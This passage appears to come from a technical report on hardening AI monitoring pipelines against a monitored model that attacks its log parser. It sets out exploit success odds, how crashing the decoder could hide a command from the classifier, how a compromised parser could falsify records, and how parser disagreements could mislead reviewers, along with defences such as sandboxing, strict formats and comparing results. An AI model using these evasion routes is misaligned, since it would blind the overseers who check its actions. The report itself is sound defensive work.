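0.075 × (1 − (255/256)ⁿ)

After a thousand attempts, the part in brackets is about 0.98, so the overall chance is about 0.07. More attempts cannot raise it above 0.075, which is the chance that the model has the right software, bug and settings. With all three right, the model will eventually guess the randomized addresses, but repeating the exploit doesn't help if any of them is wrong.

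Injection bugs usually don't depend on memory addresses, so the same text tends to have the same effect every time. If the other three conditions hold with probability 0.075, and an injection exploit then has a 0.9 chance of working, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.075 × 0.9, or 0.0675. That is 230 times the probability for the exploit that had to guess addresses. A memory-corruption exploit that found its own addresses, as FORCEDENTRY did, would have the same chance of success if it were equally reliable.

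| Attempts | Memory corruption with a 1 in 256 guess | Injection with a 0.9 chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.5% |

The injection column is based on the assumption that the remaining failures happen by chance. If they come from something fixed, such as a length limit the model has no information about, repeating the attempt does not help and the figure stays at 6.8 per cent.

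A model could do better by varying its attempts. Suppose it prepares an injection exploit for each of three possible products, each with a 0.3 chance of being the one in use. Its chance of covering the right software rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and its overall chance of success to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 20 per cent. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the model is equally likely to find a usable bug in each product. But the Samsung exploit covered seven library versions in one file, so the approach is realistic when the list of possibilities is short. The list would be much longer for an in-house monitor.

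All of these figures are for exploiting a program in the monitor, before any sandbox limits the damage.

### Crashes as alarms

How many attempts a model gets depends largely on what happens after a crash. Suppose an exploit succeeds with probability *s* on each attempt, and each failure crashes the decoder. Suppose also that people investigate each crash with probability *d*, and that an investigation ends the attack. If the model keeps trying, its chance of succeeding before anyone stops it is:

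s ÷ (s + (1 − s)d)

With *s* at 1 in 256, the chance is 0.4 per cent if people investigate every crash, 3.8 per cent if they investigate one in ten, and 28 per cent if they investigate one in a hundred. These figures assume that the model has the right software, bug and settings. Operators can therefore keep the chance low without investigating every crash, but not if they treat crashes as routine.

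A crash is easy to dismiss as harmless. Dolby's public notice about the Pixel bug played down the risk on other types of device, saying that the media player usually crashed or restarted. Google Project Zero replied that even the most severe memory-corruption bugs usually have that result. A single decoder crash may therefore be an ordinary fault or a failed exploit, and the crash alone may not show which. Investigating crashes is more practical if the decoder rarely crashes on ordinary records, so fixing minor bugs makes a crash more useful as an alarm.

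iPhones have a version of this alarm. Groß (2021) found that when an incoming message crashes the iPhone's message parser, the phone sends Apple's servers a report identifying the message. He couldn't see what Apple did with the information, but thought it would be a clear sign of repeated guessing and a weaker sign of a single failed exploit. A monitor could similarly save the record it was decoding when it crashed, which would give investigators the exploit.

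An attacker who gets caught can lose the exploit. After Citizen Lab captured FORCEDENTRY, Apple fixed the bug and NSO lost a valuable method. A model would lose its bug in the same way, and the record would also show which session sent the exploit. The company could shut down the agent and examine the work of other copies. Whether this would deter a model depends on its goals and on whether it predicts a better opportunity later.

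Some failed exploits cause no crash. If the monitor doesn't use the software the model expected, it may store the attempted exploit as odd text. Failed injections often leave the same kind of evidence. The crash alarm would miss these attempts, but the classifier or a person could still notice the text in the transcript.

A company that runs thousands of agents may also give copies of the same model thousands of first attempts. If a thousand copies each tried the guessing exploit once, against separate decoders running the same software with different addresses, the chance of at least one success would again be about 7 per cent. The copies all lack the same information, so they do no better than one model trying a thousand times. If they had the right software, they would also cause about 996 crashes across those decoders. The crash alarm therefore works best if the company collects reports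 from all its monitors in one place.

### Automatic restarts

Operators often configure servers to restart a crashed program automatically. Restarting a log decoder this way keeps gaps in the record short, but it also gives an attacker more attempts, especially if nobody reads the crash reports.

iPhones used to have this weakness. According to BlueHat IL's *A Brief History of iMessage Exploitation* (2022), an exploit from 2019 relied on repeated attempts with a delay of only ten seconds between them. In iOS 14, Apple made the delay double after every crash, up to about 20 minutes. Groß estimated that an exploit that depended on repeated crashes would now take between several hours and half a day, instead of a few minutes. At 20 minutes per attempt, an exploit with a 1 in 256 chance would take about three and a half days on average.

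A queue between the one-way link and the decoder can make automatic restarts more dangerous. Many queues keep a record until the receiving program confirms that it has finished processing it. If the decoder crashes first, it receives the same record again after restarting. Each restart gives the decoder new random addresses, so an exploit with a fixed guess gets another 1 in 256 chance of working. The model would have to send the record only once and would not need to know that the decoder had crashed.

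New addresses after each crash still help defend against Blind ROP. The operator can prevent the repeated guesses by setting a record aside after its first crash and alerting a person. The operator should treat that record as unchecked until someone has examined it. Otherwise, a model could hide a suspicious command from the classifier by putting it in a record that reliably crashes the decoder, which is much easier than taking the decoder over.

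## How can the stage that reads the model's output be isolated?

An operator can isolate the stage that reads the model's output by accepting only one simple format, reading it with code that resists memory corruption, and running that code in a short-lived sandbox with no network access. If the original records and the alarm stay outside the sandbox, a model that takes over the parser can do little more than try to falsify the few records passing through it at the time. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a design against an AI model. The best evidence comes from phones, where similar defences have stopped some attacks but failed against others, often because of a gap nobody had checked.

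### Accept one small format

The easiest defence is to give an attacker less code to attack. *Language-theoretic security* treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language with exact rules. The program checks each input against those rules before doing anything else with it. Bratus's *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design* applies this approach to military sensor data, drawing on DARPA's SafeDocs research programme. It recommends simple formats and "virtuous intolerance", under which a parser treats any departure from the format as fatal.

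BLASTPASS, an attack on iPhones discovered in 2023, was helped by a parser that accepted a malformed file. The file was a Wallet pass, which holds a ticket or boarding card. It lacked several required files, so Apple's ordinary software for displaying passes rejected it, but the parser that prepared message previews accepted it. One picture in the pass had the wrong file extension and carried 5.5 megabytes of metadata, which caused nearly half a million memory allocations when the phone read it. Google Project Zero suggests that Apple limit the size of this metadata or reject the repeated field names it contained.

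An AI monitor has to accept strange text, but it can reject any record that is malformed. The company's own transcript writer structures the records, so a malformed one always means something has gone wrong. In the running example, each record could consist of a session number, a record number, a time, an event type code and one text field, each with a maximum length. The decoder would reject unknown or repeated field names, nested lists and invalid characters. The text field could still hold anything the model wrote, including the arguments of its tool calls. An AI classifier can read those arguments as text, so the monitor doesn't need to parse them again.

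Rejecting a bad record is safer than repairing it. Bratus advises against "input sanitization", which means finding known dangerous sequences in data and changing them. Whether a complicated message is valid usually depends on the whole message, so attackers can get past such a filter or even use its changes to make harmless input dangerous. The vendor brochure *Secure UK government networks & systems* points out that antivirus software, which scans for known threats, also needs an open channel for updates, which is a risk on an isolated network.

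Operators should also remove decoders they don't need. On the Pixel 9, two separate programs decode incoming audio messages using every decoder on the phone, including the Dolby decoder that researchers exploited. Android phones cannot record audio in Dolby's formats, so genuine messages almost never use them. Google Project Zero recommends removing such decoders from the path of incoming messages. In the running example, the decompressor is an obvious candidate for removal. The link might then have to carry several times as much data, but the monitor would have one fewer parser.

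A strict format makes it less likely that the model can reach a vulnerability. It also helps against some injection bugs. The LangChain flaw, for example, needed a structured value that this format would not allow. The format doesn't help if the text itself is the problem, as with a script that runs in a log viewer. The main drawback is that the monitor can no longer look inside images or archives. Engineers also have to coordinate every change to the format, because an update to the transcript writer alone could make all its records invalid.

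### Convert complex files, then verify them

Some companies will want their monitor to inspect images or documents anyway. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a pattern for importing such data safely. The importer converts each file to a much simpler format, then verifies the simple version before any complex software processes it. For example, a converter could turn a picture into a plain grid of colours preceded by its width and height. The verifier would need to check little more than whether the grid had the right number of entries.

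The converter still parses the original file, so a hostile file might compromise it. It therefore belongs on the untrusted side of a one-way link, with the verifier on the trusted side. A compromised converter can send anything, but the verifier accepts only well-formed grids. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes imports that combine hardware-enforced one-way flow with a "protocol break", in which the sender's connection ends at the boundary and only the content continues. For the highest risks, an operator can build the verifier as a hardware circuit, which leaves an attacker very little to corrupt.

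Everfox warns that a single program that checks complicated files directly has to examine them in detail and may mishandle unusual or invalid data, which could let an attacker take control of it. Everfox sells conversion products and so has an interest in the answer, but FireEye's appliance did fail in a similar way.

Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the NCSC published six new design principles and stopped recommending the previous ones for new systems. New patterns will also replace the original import pattern over time, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. Converting and verifying still seem to fit the new guidance, which describes a pipeline of functions that build confidence in data as it moves between areas of different trust.

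NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) is also meant for organisations facing attackers who can make or obtain zero-day exploits and chain several together. It warns against treating a single appliance between two networks as a way to eliminate risk.

New Zealand's GCSB also asks for the verification step. It requires agencies to validate all data that passes through a content filter on systems classified Confidential or above, and to block whatever fails. It recommends the same for all other systems.

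Conversion makes bugs in the complex software behind the verifier harder to reach. An attacker that takes over the converter remains on the monitored side, but could still falsify the converted files. Conversion also discards details that might be evidence. If a model hides a message in an image's metadata, the classifier won't see it because the grid of colours doesn't include metadata. The operator can keep the original file unopened in case an investigator needs it.

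Transcripts don't need this kind of conversion, but they can benefit from a related idea called a *canonical form*, in which each record has only one valid written form. The transcript writer would always put the fields in the same order, leave out optional spaces and escape each character the same way. A separate program could then check the parser by turning the parsed fields back into a record and comparing it with the original.

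### Write the parser in safer code

The Dolby decoder provides an unusually direct test of compiler-added memory checks. The version that runs on iPhones and Macs has the same bug, but it is compiled with the -fbounds-safety option, whose checks stop the bug from writing outside its intended block of memory. When Google Project Zero published its findings, it had not managed to exploit the bug on those devices, although it had taken over the decoder on the Pixel 9.

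This is good evidence because the same team attacked the same bug with and without the check, though it is only one bug. Bounds checks would not stop every kind of memory corruption. For example, in the use-after-free bug that Calif found in PHP, the program read memory it had already released, so the position it read might have been within bounds. A failed bounds check usually stops the program, so the attacker causes a crash instead of taking control, and the operator still needs a plan for crashes.

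Hardware protection can also miss some bugs. Apple's newer devices can detect many kinds of memory misuse, but Google Project Zero says that without the bounds checks, this detection would not have stopped the Dolby bug, because the decoder manages its own memory. Pixel phones have had a related feature since the Pixel 8, but it is off unless users turn on a special protection mode.

Memory-safe languages prevent most use-after-free bugs and most overflows. These bugs can still occur in code that bypasses the language's safety rules, which is where Mythos Preview found its bug in a virtual machine monitor. Apple wrote most of BlastDoor, the iPhone's message parser, in Swift, which is largely memory-safe, but Groß found that it still passed XML and some stored objects to older parsers written in C and Objective-C. A log decoder written in a safe language is similarly less protected if it calls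 an old C library to read JSON.

Bratus goes further and argues that nobody should write parsers by hand for systems that need high assurance. Developers should instead write a machine-readable description of the format and have a tool generate the parser from it. The description has to include relationships between fields, such as a stated length that must match the actual length. Programmers often forget to check these, as OpenSSL's developers did with Heartbleed. SafeDocs produced several such tools, including DaeDaLus, which generates memory-safe parsers, and Hammer, a C library developers can also use from other languages.

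EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, also produces computer-checked mathematical proofs. It generates C code from a format description and proves that the code never accesses memory it shouldn't and accepts only data that fits the description. Microsoft uses it to check network messages in Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines. EverParse is mainly for binary formats, so a company using it for transcripts would probably have to replace JSON with a simple binary layout.

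The proof covers only the parser. The description might be wrong, and the store or log viewer could still mishandle a correctly parsed record. The parser must also finish its checks before other code uses the data. The image decoder that BLASTPASS attacked detected the malformed data only after using it to fill a table and writing past the table's end.

Safer code reduces the chance that the parser contains an exploitable memory bug. Bounds checks are probably the best choice for an existing C decoder, since they require much less work than a rewrite, though they slow the program somewhat. A new decoder can be written in a memory-safe language. Neither measure would stop an injection bug like Log4Shell.

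### Run it in a disposable sandbox

Apple introduced BlastDoor in 2020 to contain attacks that arrive in messages. Groß found that it had no outbound network access, almost no access to files and no way to communicate with hardware drivers. It received the raw message and returned a simple structured version. Separate programs downloaded attachments, stored messages and sent receipts, so code that took over BlastDoor could not do these things directly. Citizen Lab, which had found an iMessage exploit used against journalists, believed the exploit did not work on phones with the new protections.

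NSO Group's FORCEDENTRY exploit succeeded by attacking a parser outside BlastDoor. Apple wanted animated GIFs to loop endlessly, so another program changed a setting in each one before the phone displayed the message. According to Beer and Groß, the function it called decoded the picture and wrote a new one, although its name suggested that it only copied the file. The function guessed the format from the file's contents, which exposed more than 20 image decoders, probably containing hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Apple moved GIF decoding into BlastDoor in iOS 15, released in September 2021. The following month, an update to iOS 14 restricted the formats that the other program could open.

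The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, says designers of such systems must ensure that nothing can bypass the security components. In a monitor, the bypass might be a small program that reads each record to choose its queue, or one that generates previews for reviewers. An operator should list every program that opens a transcript, even if that isn't the program's main purpose.

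The BLASTPASS exploit took over a parser inside BlastDoor. Google Project Zero found that the attackers' code then began reading the phone's later messages itself. The code handled up to 100 requests while waiting for a message with a key to decrypt the next stage of the attack. Nobody outside NSO is known to have seen that stage, but Project Zero thinks it very likely contained a sandbox escape.

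The strongest argument for making a monitor's sandbox disposable is that it limits how long a takeover lasts. If a decoder runs for weeks, a model that takes it over once can falsify every later record and use those records to send the decoder new instructions. If the operator destroys the sandbox after each record, the model has to take over the decoder again every time.

The sandbox also needs regular checks, because its restrictions can loosen. Groß found in 2021 that BlastDoor could not reach hardware drivers. The version that Google Project Zero examined after BLASTPASS could reach a few, including some for graphics. Apple may have needed to allow this because BlastDoor was decoding more images by then.

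Android's standard design includes a *system-call filter* for media decoders, which limits the requests a program can make to the core of the operating system. The Dolby decoder on the Pixel 9 had no such filter, although several other Android phones did. Google Project Zero estimates that the filter would have added at least one person-month to the eight person-weeks the decoder exploit took.

The researchers still needed to escape the decoder's sandbox, from which code could reach a driver called BigWave. Google Project Zero explains that Seth Jenkins looked for a flaw in that driver while his colleagues worked on the decoder. He found one after reviewing the driver for less than a day, though his team had spent about four weeks building an analysis tool. A basic exploit took another three weeks. The whole attack needed only two bugs, one in the decoder and one in the driver. KASLR could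 have added about six weeks, but a problem known since 2016 kept it from working properly on Pixel phones.

Google initially rated both bugs as only moderately severe, the decoder bug because a sandbox contained the decoder, and the driver bug because an attacker had to take over another program first. Each rating therefore relied on a defence that the other bug could defeat. An operator can avoid this mistake by assuming that the parser is already compromised when deciding how urgently to fix the sandbox.

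A log decoder needs far fewer permissions than a phone's media decoder. It reads bytes from one source, writes parsed fields to one destination and doesn't need a graphics driver. Linux has a mode that lets a program do little more than read and write files that are already open, and exit. A carefully written decoder could run under restrictions close to these.

The decoder needs tight restrictions because a model that took it over could attack the kernel from inside the monitor's machine. Mythos Preview successfully attacked Linux from that kind of position, but never over a network. The system-call filter makes most of the kernel's bugs unreachable, and a separate virtual machine adds another barrier.

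Replacing the sandbox more often improves security but takes more processor time. As an invented example, suppose that a monitor receives 1,000 records a second and that starting a sandbox takes 10 milliseconds of processor time. Starting a new sandbox for every record would keep ten processor cores busy. Starting one for every 100 records would use a tenth of a core, but a successful attack could then affect up to 100 records. If the operator collected all 100 before parsing them and an agent produced one every five seconds, the first record would reach the classifier more than eight minutes late. Each sandbox should handle records from only one session, so that one agent can't falsify another agent's records.

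A sandbox doesn't make the parser harder to take over. Google Project Zero argues that process isolation makes attacks longer without necessarily shrinking the code an attacker can reach at the start, so the format has to be small even with a good sandbox.

### Keep the record and the alarm outside

An operator can limit the damage from a compromised parser by saving each record before parsing it. A small program, here called the receiver, would take the bytes from the one-way link, add them to a store and pass a copy to the sandbox. It would need to detect where each record started and ended, but would never interpret the text. The sandbox would have no access to the store, so a compromised parser could not alter the saved records.

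The receiver should count the bytes or records it stores, compare its count with the numbers the collector assigned, and raise an alarm if there is a gap. The collector can also send a short message every minute when the agent is idle, so that silence is suspicious too. These checks would reveal a collector that had stopped sending records, but not one that was sending false records with the right numbers.

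The alarm also needs to cover failures inside the sandbox. The process that sends messages to BlastDoor can detect when BlastDoor crashes because it runs separately. A monitor can use the same arrangement, with a time limit in case the parser stalls. If a record fails its checks, the operator can follow the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and keep it in quarantine until someone has reviewed it and decided whether to release it.

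This policy is called *failing closed* because a fault stops the activity instead of letting it continue unchecked. The agent has to stop too, or it could keep working while its records were in quarantine. The operator could have a person shut down the agent, or give the agent permission to run that expires unless someone renews it.

Failing closed prevents the model from gaining an unsupervised period by crashing its monitor, but it also means that every crash interrupts work. Suppose a company's agents produce two million records a day. If one record in a million breaks the format's rules by accident, there will be about two alarms a day, which people can investigate. If the rate is one in 10,000, there will be about 200, and someone will probably be tempted to loosen the rules. Strict formats and reliable transcript writers therefore make failing closed much more practical.

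Stopping the agent, like any visible response to a crash, also gives it some feedback. Apple may have tried to make similar feedback less useful to attackers on iPhones. After a message crashed BlastDoor in Groß's experiments, Apple's server began sending delivery receipts for messages that the phone had not yet processed. Groß thought this might be meant to confuse attackers, but could not confirm it.

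### What a compromised parser could still do

In an isolated version of the running example, the transcript writer puts each record into canonical form and the collector sends it uncompressed. The receiver saves the original, and a disposable sandbox parses a copy. A small program called the checker then rebuilds the record from the parsed fields. If the rebuilt record differs from the original by even one character, the checker raises an alarm. Otherwise it passes the fields to the classifier.

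| Component | What it does with the model's text | What it can write to | What an attacker would gain by taking it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Stores and copies it without interpreting it | The store of original records, by adding to the end only | Could drop or falsify new records |
| Parser in its sandbox | Decodes it | The checker's input | Could send false fields to the checker for one batch of records |
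| Checker | Re-encodes it and compares it with the original | The classifier's queue and the alarm | Could pass false records to the classifier |
| Classifier and log viewer | Scores or displays it | Scores, alarms and the reviewer's screen | Could hide activity from the reviewer |

Suppose the model exploits the parser to run its own code in the sandbox. That code could read the records in its batch, but these come from the model's own session. It couldn't send anything out or change a stored record. If it deleted a suspicious command from the parsed version, the comparison with the original would fail. If it crashed or returned nothing, the alarm would go off.

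Without the checker, the monitor would still limit the damage, but more slowly. The compromised parser could give the classifier a normal-looking transcript that omits the suspicious command, without triggering an alert. The original would remain in the store, where a later inspection with an uncompromised parser could find the command, but by then the agent might have had hours or days to act.

The attacker's best remaining option would be to find a second vulnerability, either in the sandbox or in the checker. The checker receives whatever bytes the compromised parser sends, so its input also needs a strict format with fixed length limits. It can be much simpler than the parser because it only has to write the record in its one permitted form and compare two byte strings. The receiver needs just as much care because it handles every record, and no later stage would detect a false one it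 had stored.

Isolating the ingestion stage doesn't protect the programs that come after it. A script in the text field is valid text, so it would pass every check and reach the log viewer intact. The viewer needs its own protection, starting with code that displays markup and control characters as harmless text. Reviewers could also read transcripts on computers with no internet connection, though this would be slower and less convenient.

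## Do several different parsers protect better than one?

Several different parsers protect a monitor better than one only if the monitor isolates them from each other and raises an alarm when their results differ. A model then has to exploit all of them with the same record. If the monitor doesn't compare their results, extra parsers can make it less safe, because the model can attack whichever is weakest. The benefit also depends on the parsers having different faults, but experiments with human programmers and AI systems have found that separately written programs share many faults.

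### Two kinds of diversity

A company can have separate teams independently write parsers for the same format, which is called *N-version programming*, where N is the number of versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that N versions cost about N times as much as one. Until language models made code cheap, the idea mostly interested people working on safety-critical systems.

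The company can also start with one program and compile or arrange each copy differently. Pucella and Schneider (2006), in *Independence from obfuscation*, explain that attacks typically depend on details such as memory layout, so different copies are less likely to share vulnerabilities. This does little against injection bugs, because the copies still use the same logic, and if one mistakes part of the model's text for a new record, they all will.

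### What comparison catches

In the running example, the receiver could send each record to two parsers in separate sandboxes. A small program would compare the results and pass them on only if they matched. If the model took over one parser and made it delete a suspicious command, the other would still report the command, and the mismatch would raise an alarm even if nobody had known about the bug.

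N-version systems often take a majority vote so that they can keep running when one version fails. Systems that can stop safely can instead do so when their versions disagree. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes a wing-flap control system on the Airbus A310 that ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. A monitor can quarantine the record and stop the agent when its parsers disagree.

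Comparing the parsers' results protects much less if the model can take over the parsers one at a time. A compromised parser could keep giving correct results until a later record compromised the second one, after which both could give the same false result. Disposable sandboxes make this harder, because the model has to compromise both parsers before the operator replaces either. The parsers also shouldn't share writable storage. *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) warns that a compromised server can alter stored data in a way that compromises its replacement.

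A monitor gets much of this protection without a second parser if it rebuilds each record from its parsed fields and compares the result with the original. A second parser is more useful for formats that can encode the same content in several ways, such as most image formats.

### Copies that no single address fits

*N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) proposed running copies of a program designed so that certain kinds of attack cannot succeed against all of them with the same input. For example, one copy of a decoder could use only addresses that begin with 0, and the other only addresses that begin with 1. If an exploit redirects the processor to a fixed address, that address is invalid in at least one copy, which crashes and exposes the attack.

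Unlike address randomisation, which protects a program only while its addresses are secret, this method works even if the attacker knows all of them. That would be useful for a monitor whose code the model may have read.

The protection works only against particular types of attack. The prototype in *N-Variant Systems* covered attacks that used absolute memory addresses or ran injected code. An exploit might work in both copies if it calculated addresses inside the target, as FORCEDENTRY did, or if it changed only the last few digits of an address.

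Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, in *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, extended the method to a class of attacks that corrupt data. One copy might store "needs review" as 1 and the other as 0, so if an attack wrote the same value to both, it would mean "needs review" in only one of them.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write their own version of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program.

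The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If failures were independent, the chance that at least two programs would fail on a given test would be:

1 − P₀ − P₁

Here P₀ is the chance that no program fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. If the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would lead to about 126 tests in a million on which two or more failed. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

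About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and the shared faults occurred in programs from both universities. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one program failed to handle one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different programmers make the same mistakes there. In a log decoder, those parts might include incomplete characters and deep nesting.

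Knight and Leveson said that their result might not apply to other programs, and that N-version programming could still be useful even if it was less reliable than the theory predicted. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about the experiment.

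The experiment could underestimate the danger to a monitor, because it used random tests, whereas an attacker would search for the rare inputs that defeat both parsers. It could also overestimate the danger, because it counted two programs as failing together even if their wrong answers differed, and comparing the answers would reveal the difference. A memory-corruption exploit would have to work in two different programs at once and make them produce identical false results, which is probably much harder than exploiting either one. A shared misunderstanding of the format is more dangerous because it can produce the same wrong answer in both parsers with no extra work by the attacker.

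### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

If a company uses AI to write both of its parsers, the same model or closely related models may write them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. If these programs had failed independently, at least two would have been expected to fail together on about 115 of the million further tests, but this happened on 429.

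The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points, when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Ron and colleagues could compare failures for 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, and in 87 of those pairs, both programs failed exactly the same tests.

Combining programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. But some groups of three failed 419 times because at least two members shared a fault. More than half of the individual programs never failed, so a company that happened to choose one of those would gain nothing from the vote, at least on these tests.

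A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), covers 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote gave only 24 per cent of the improvement expected from independent failures. Using different programming languages helped somewhat, while varying the prompts made little difference.

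The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, which an attacker would probably try. However, failures in the strongest models' programs overlapped less with those in other models' programs. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models, so parsers written by those models might share fewer faults.

AI systems also tend to make the same types of security mistake. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) listed the ten most common weakness types for each of eight models and found only 11 distinct types across all the lists. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) found that nine of 17 vulnerability classes appeared in code from all three tools it compared, but it examined only nine scripts and relied on another AI tool to review them. Sharing a type of weakness is less serious than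 sharing a fault, because two parsers can both have buffer overflows but in different places, so that no single record would trigger both.

*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's habits can make its security flaws partly predictable. The researchers profiled six models by recording which flaws tended to accompany visible features of a web application, such as a login page, and used the profiles to predict flaws in new applications without seeing the code. Using a different model's profile reduced the share of flaws they predicted by 16.4 percentage points, or about a quarter. The models therefore had some distinct habits but shared many others.

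A monitored model might be able to predict some flaws in a parser written by a related model by considering how it would write one itself. Kordonsky and colleagues did not test this, and they studied web applications and used automated scanners to identify the flaws. Still, a company that wants two parsers would probably do better to pair an established library written by people with a new parser from an AI model than to ask one model for both.

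### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two parsers has a 0.1 chance of containing an exploitable bug. If the bugs are independent, the chance that both parsers have one is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If a bug in the first parser has a 0.5 chance of also being in the second, the chance is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. In that case, adding the second parser halves the risk instead of cutting it to a tenth.

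Now suppose that the parsers share a machine and the model can control the monitor by taking over either one. If their bugs are independent, the chance that at least one parser is exploitable is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, almost twice the 0.1 risk of using a single parser.

| Arrangement | Independent bugs | Second parser shares the first's flaw half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One parser | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two isolated parsers that must agree | 0.01 | 0.05 |
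| Two parsers, where taking over either is enough | 0.19 | 0.15 |

A third parser does not necessarily improve on two. Suppose each parser has a 0.1 chance of having an exploitable bug, independently of the others. If the monitor takes a majority vote of three parsers, the model needs exploitable bugs in at least two of them. The chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 0.028, nearly three times the 0.01 chance with two parsers that must agree. Requiring all three to agree would lower the chance to 0.001.

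These are the chances that the necessary bugs exist. A successful attack would be less likely, because the model would still have to find the bugs and exploit both parsers together. But requiring the parsers to agree also makes the monitor easier to interrupt, because a bug that crashes either parser would stop it.

### Disagreements about harmless records

Two correct parsers can disagree about a harmless record if the format doesn't fully specify how to read it. For example, one JSON parser might round a very long number that another stores exactly. Before Knight and Leveson's experiment, a team at the Research Triangle Institute had a similar problem with the same anti-missile task. Programs that did equivalent calculations in a different order got slightly different results, which looked like failures. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all their programmers the same function for comparing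 numbers, but its limited precision contributed to the mistakes with cosines.

*The HTTP Garden* (2024) compared programs that read HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request web pages. It found too many discrepancies to trace them all to their underlying bugs, either by hand or automatically.

Ignoring disagreements would be risky, since *CornerCase* (2026), a study of network software, notes that they often indicate real bugs or ambiguities in the specification. A better solution is a small, strict format, which leaves few ways for two parsers to disagree.

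### When two readers see different records

Different parsers can create a new vulnerability if the monitor uses one to prepare records for the classifier and another to display them to people. The model could then exploit the monitor with a record that the two parsers interpret differently, without corrupting memory or taking over either parser. For example, if a JSON object contains the same field name twice, one parser may keep the first value while the other keeps the last. The classifier could receive a harmless command and raise no alarm, so nobody would look at the record. Or the classifier could flag a dangerous command, but the reviewer would see a harmless one and dismiss the alarm.

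Scanners for malicious files already have this problem. If a scanner reads a file differently from the program that later loads it, the scanner may miss something the program will run. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) studies this problem in pickle files, a format Python programs use to save objects. It also cites a study of 15 parsers for web addresses, which found that such differences could be used to bypass scanners.

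In AI monitoring, the agent's framework is the equivalent of the loader, because it parses the model's tool calls and executes them. If the monitor parses the same text differently, it may evaluate a command that the framework never ran. The transcript writer can prevent this by recording the exact command the framework executed, alongside the model's original text.

Inside the monitor, the classifier and the log viewer should both receive the same parsed fields, so that neither has to parse the record again. *The HTTP Garden* gives a similar reason for preferring newer versions of HTTP, which are less prone to these attacks partly because fewer programs implement them. A company that uses two parsers for safety should therefore compare their results first, then send one agreed version to every program that reads the record.

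## Can defenders find the bugs first?

A monitor's owner can probably find most of the parser bugs a monitored model of similar ability would find, because the owner has much better access to the software. The owner also has to fix those bugs and search again each time a stronger model appears. The best recent test case is PHP2Shell, a pair of old flaws in the programming language PHP, which roughly 70 per cent of websites use. Two security companies found them with AI tools in August 2026, but the fix did not come out until late October.

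### The owner's advantages

The monitor's owner has its full source code, its exact build and settings, and a way to detect when an input crashes it. The owner can send the decoder any bytes, run the search for weeks and discard thousands of failures. A monitored model may have to guess which software it is attacking. Its experiments also appear in a transcript, and a failed attempt may alert someone.

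The owner can also start searching first. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, predicts in Khaleej Times' *Tech debt coming due* (2026) that developers will use AI tools to find bugs in software before they deploy it. The search can be inexpensive. Searchlight Cyber says its WordPress exploit took $25 of computing and that exploit brokers would pay orders of magnitude more for it.

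An AI company can also use copies of the monitored model to search for parser bugs. A copy with the parser's source code and a crash oracle should find nearly every bug that the monitored copy could find with less information. The company should use other models too, in case a copy doesn't report every bug it finds.

The owner can fix every memory error it finds without building an exploit or working out whether anyone could use the error. But it has to remove every usable bug, because the model needs only one.

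### PHP2Shell

Both flaws were in how PHP's core engine manages memory after a serious error, not in a text parser. According to PHP's advisory in its *News Archive* (2026), the first (CVE-2026-109618) could occur when PHP ran out of memory while preparing the data for a web request. PHP then abandoned the request, and its clean-up code might treat half-finished data as valid. In the second (CVE-2026-109619), some internal data persisted after the memory that held it was freed, and the next request in the same process might use that data before PHP reset it. An outsider could exploit either flaw to run code without logging in.

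A log decoder could contain similar mistakes, especially if it tries to continue after a record exceeds its memory limit. Decoding each record in a fresh sandbox would prevent data left over from one record from affecting later ones.

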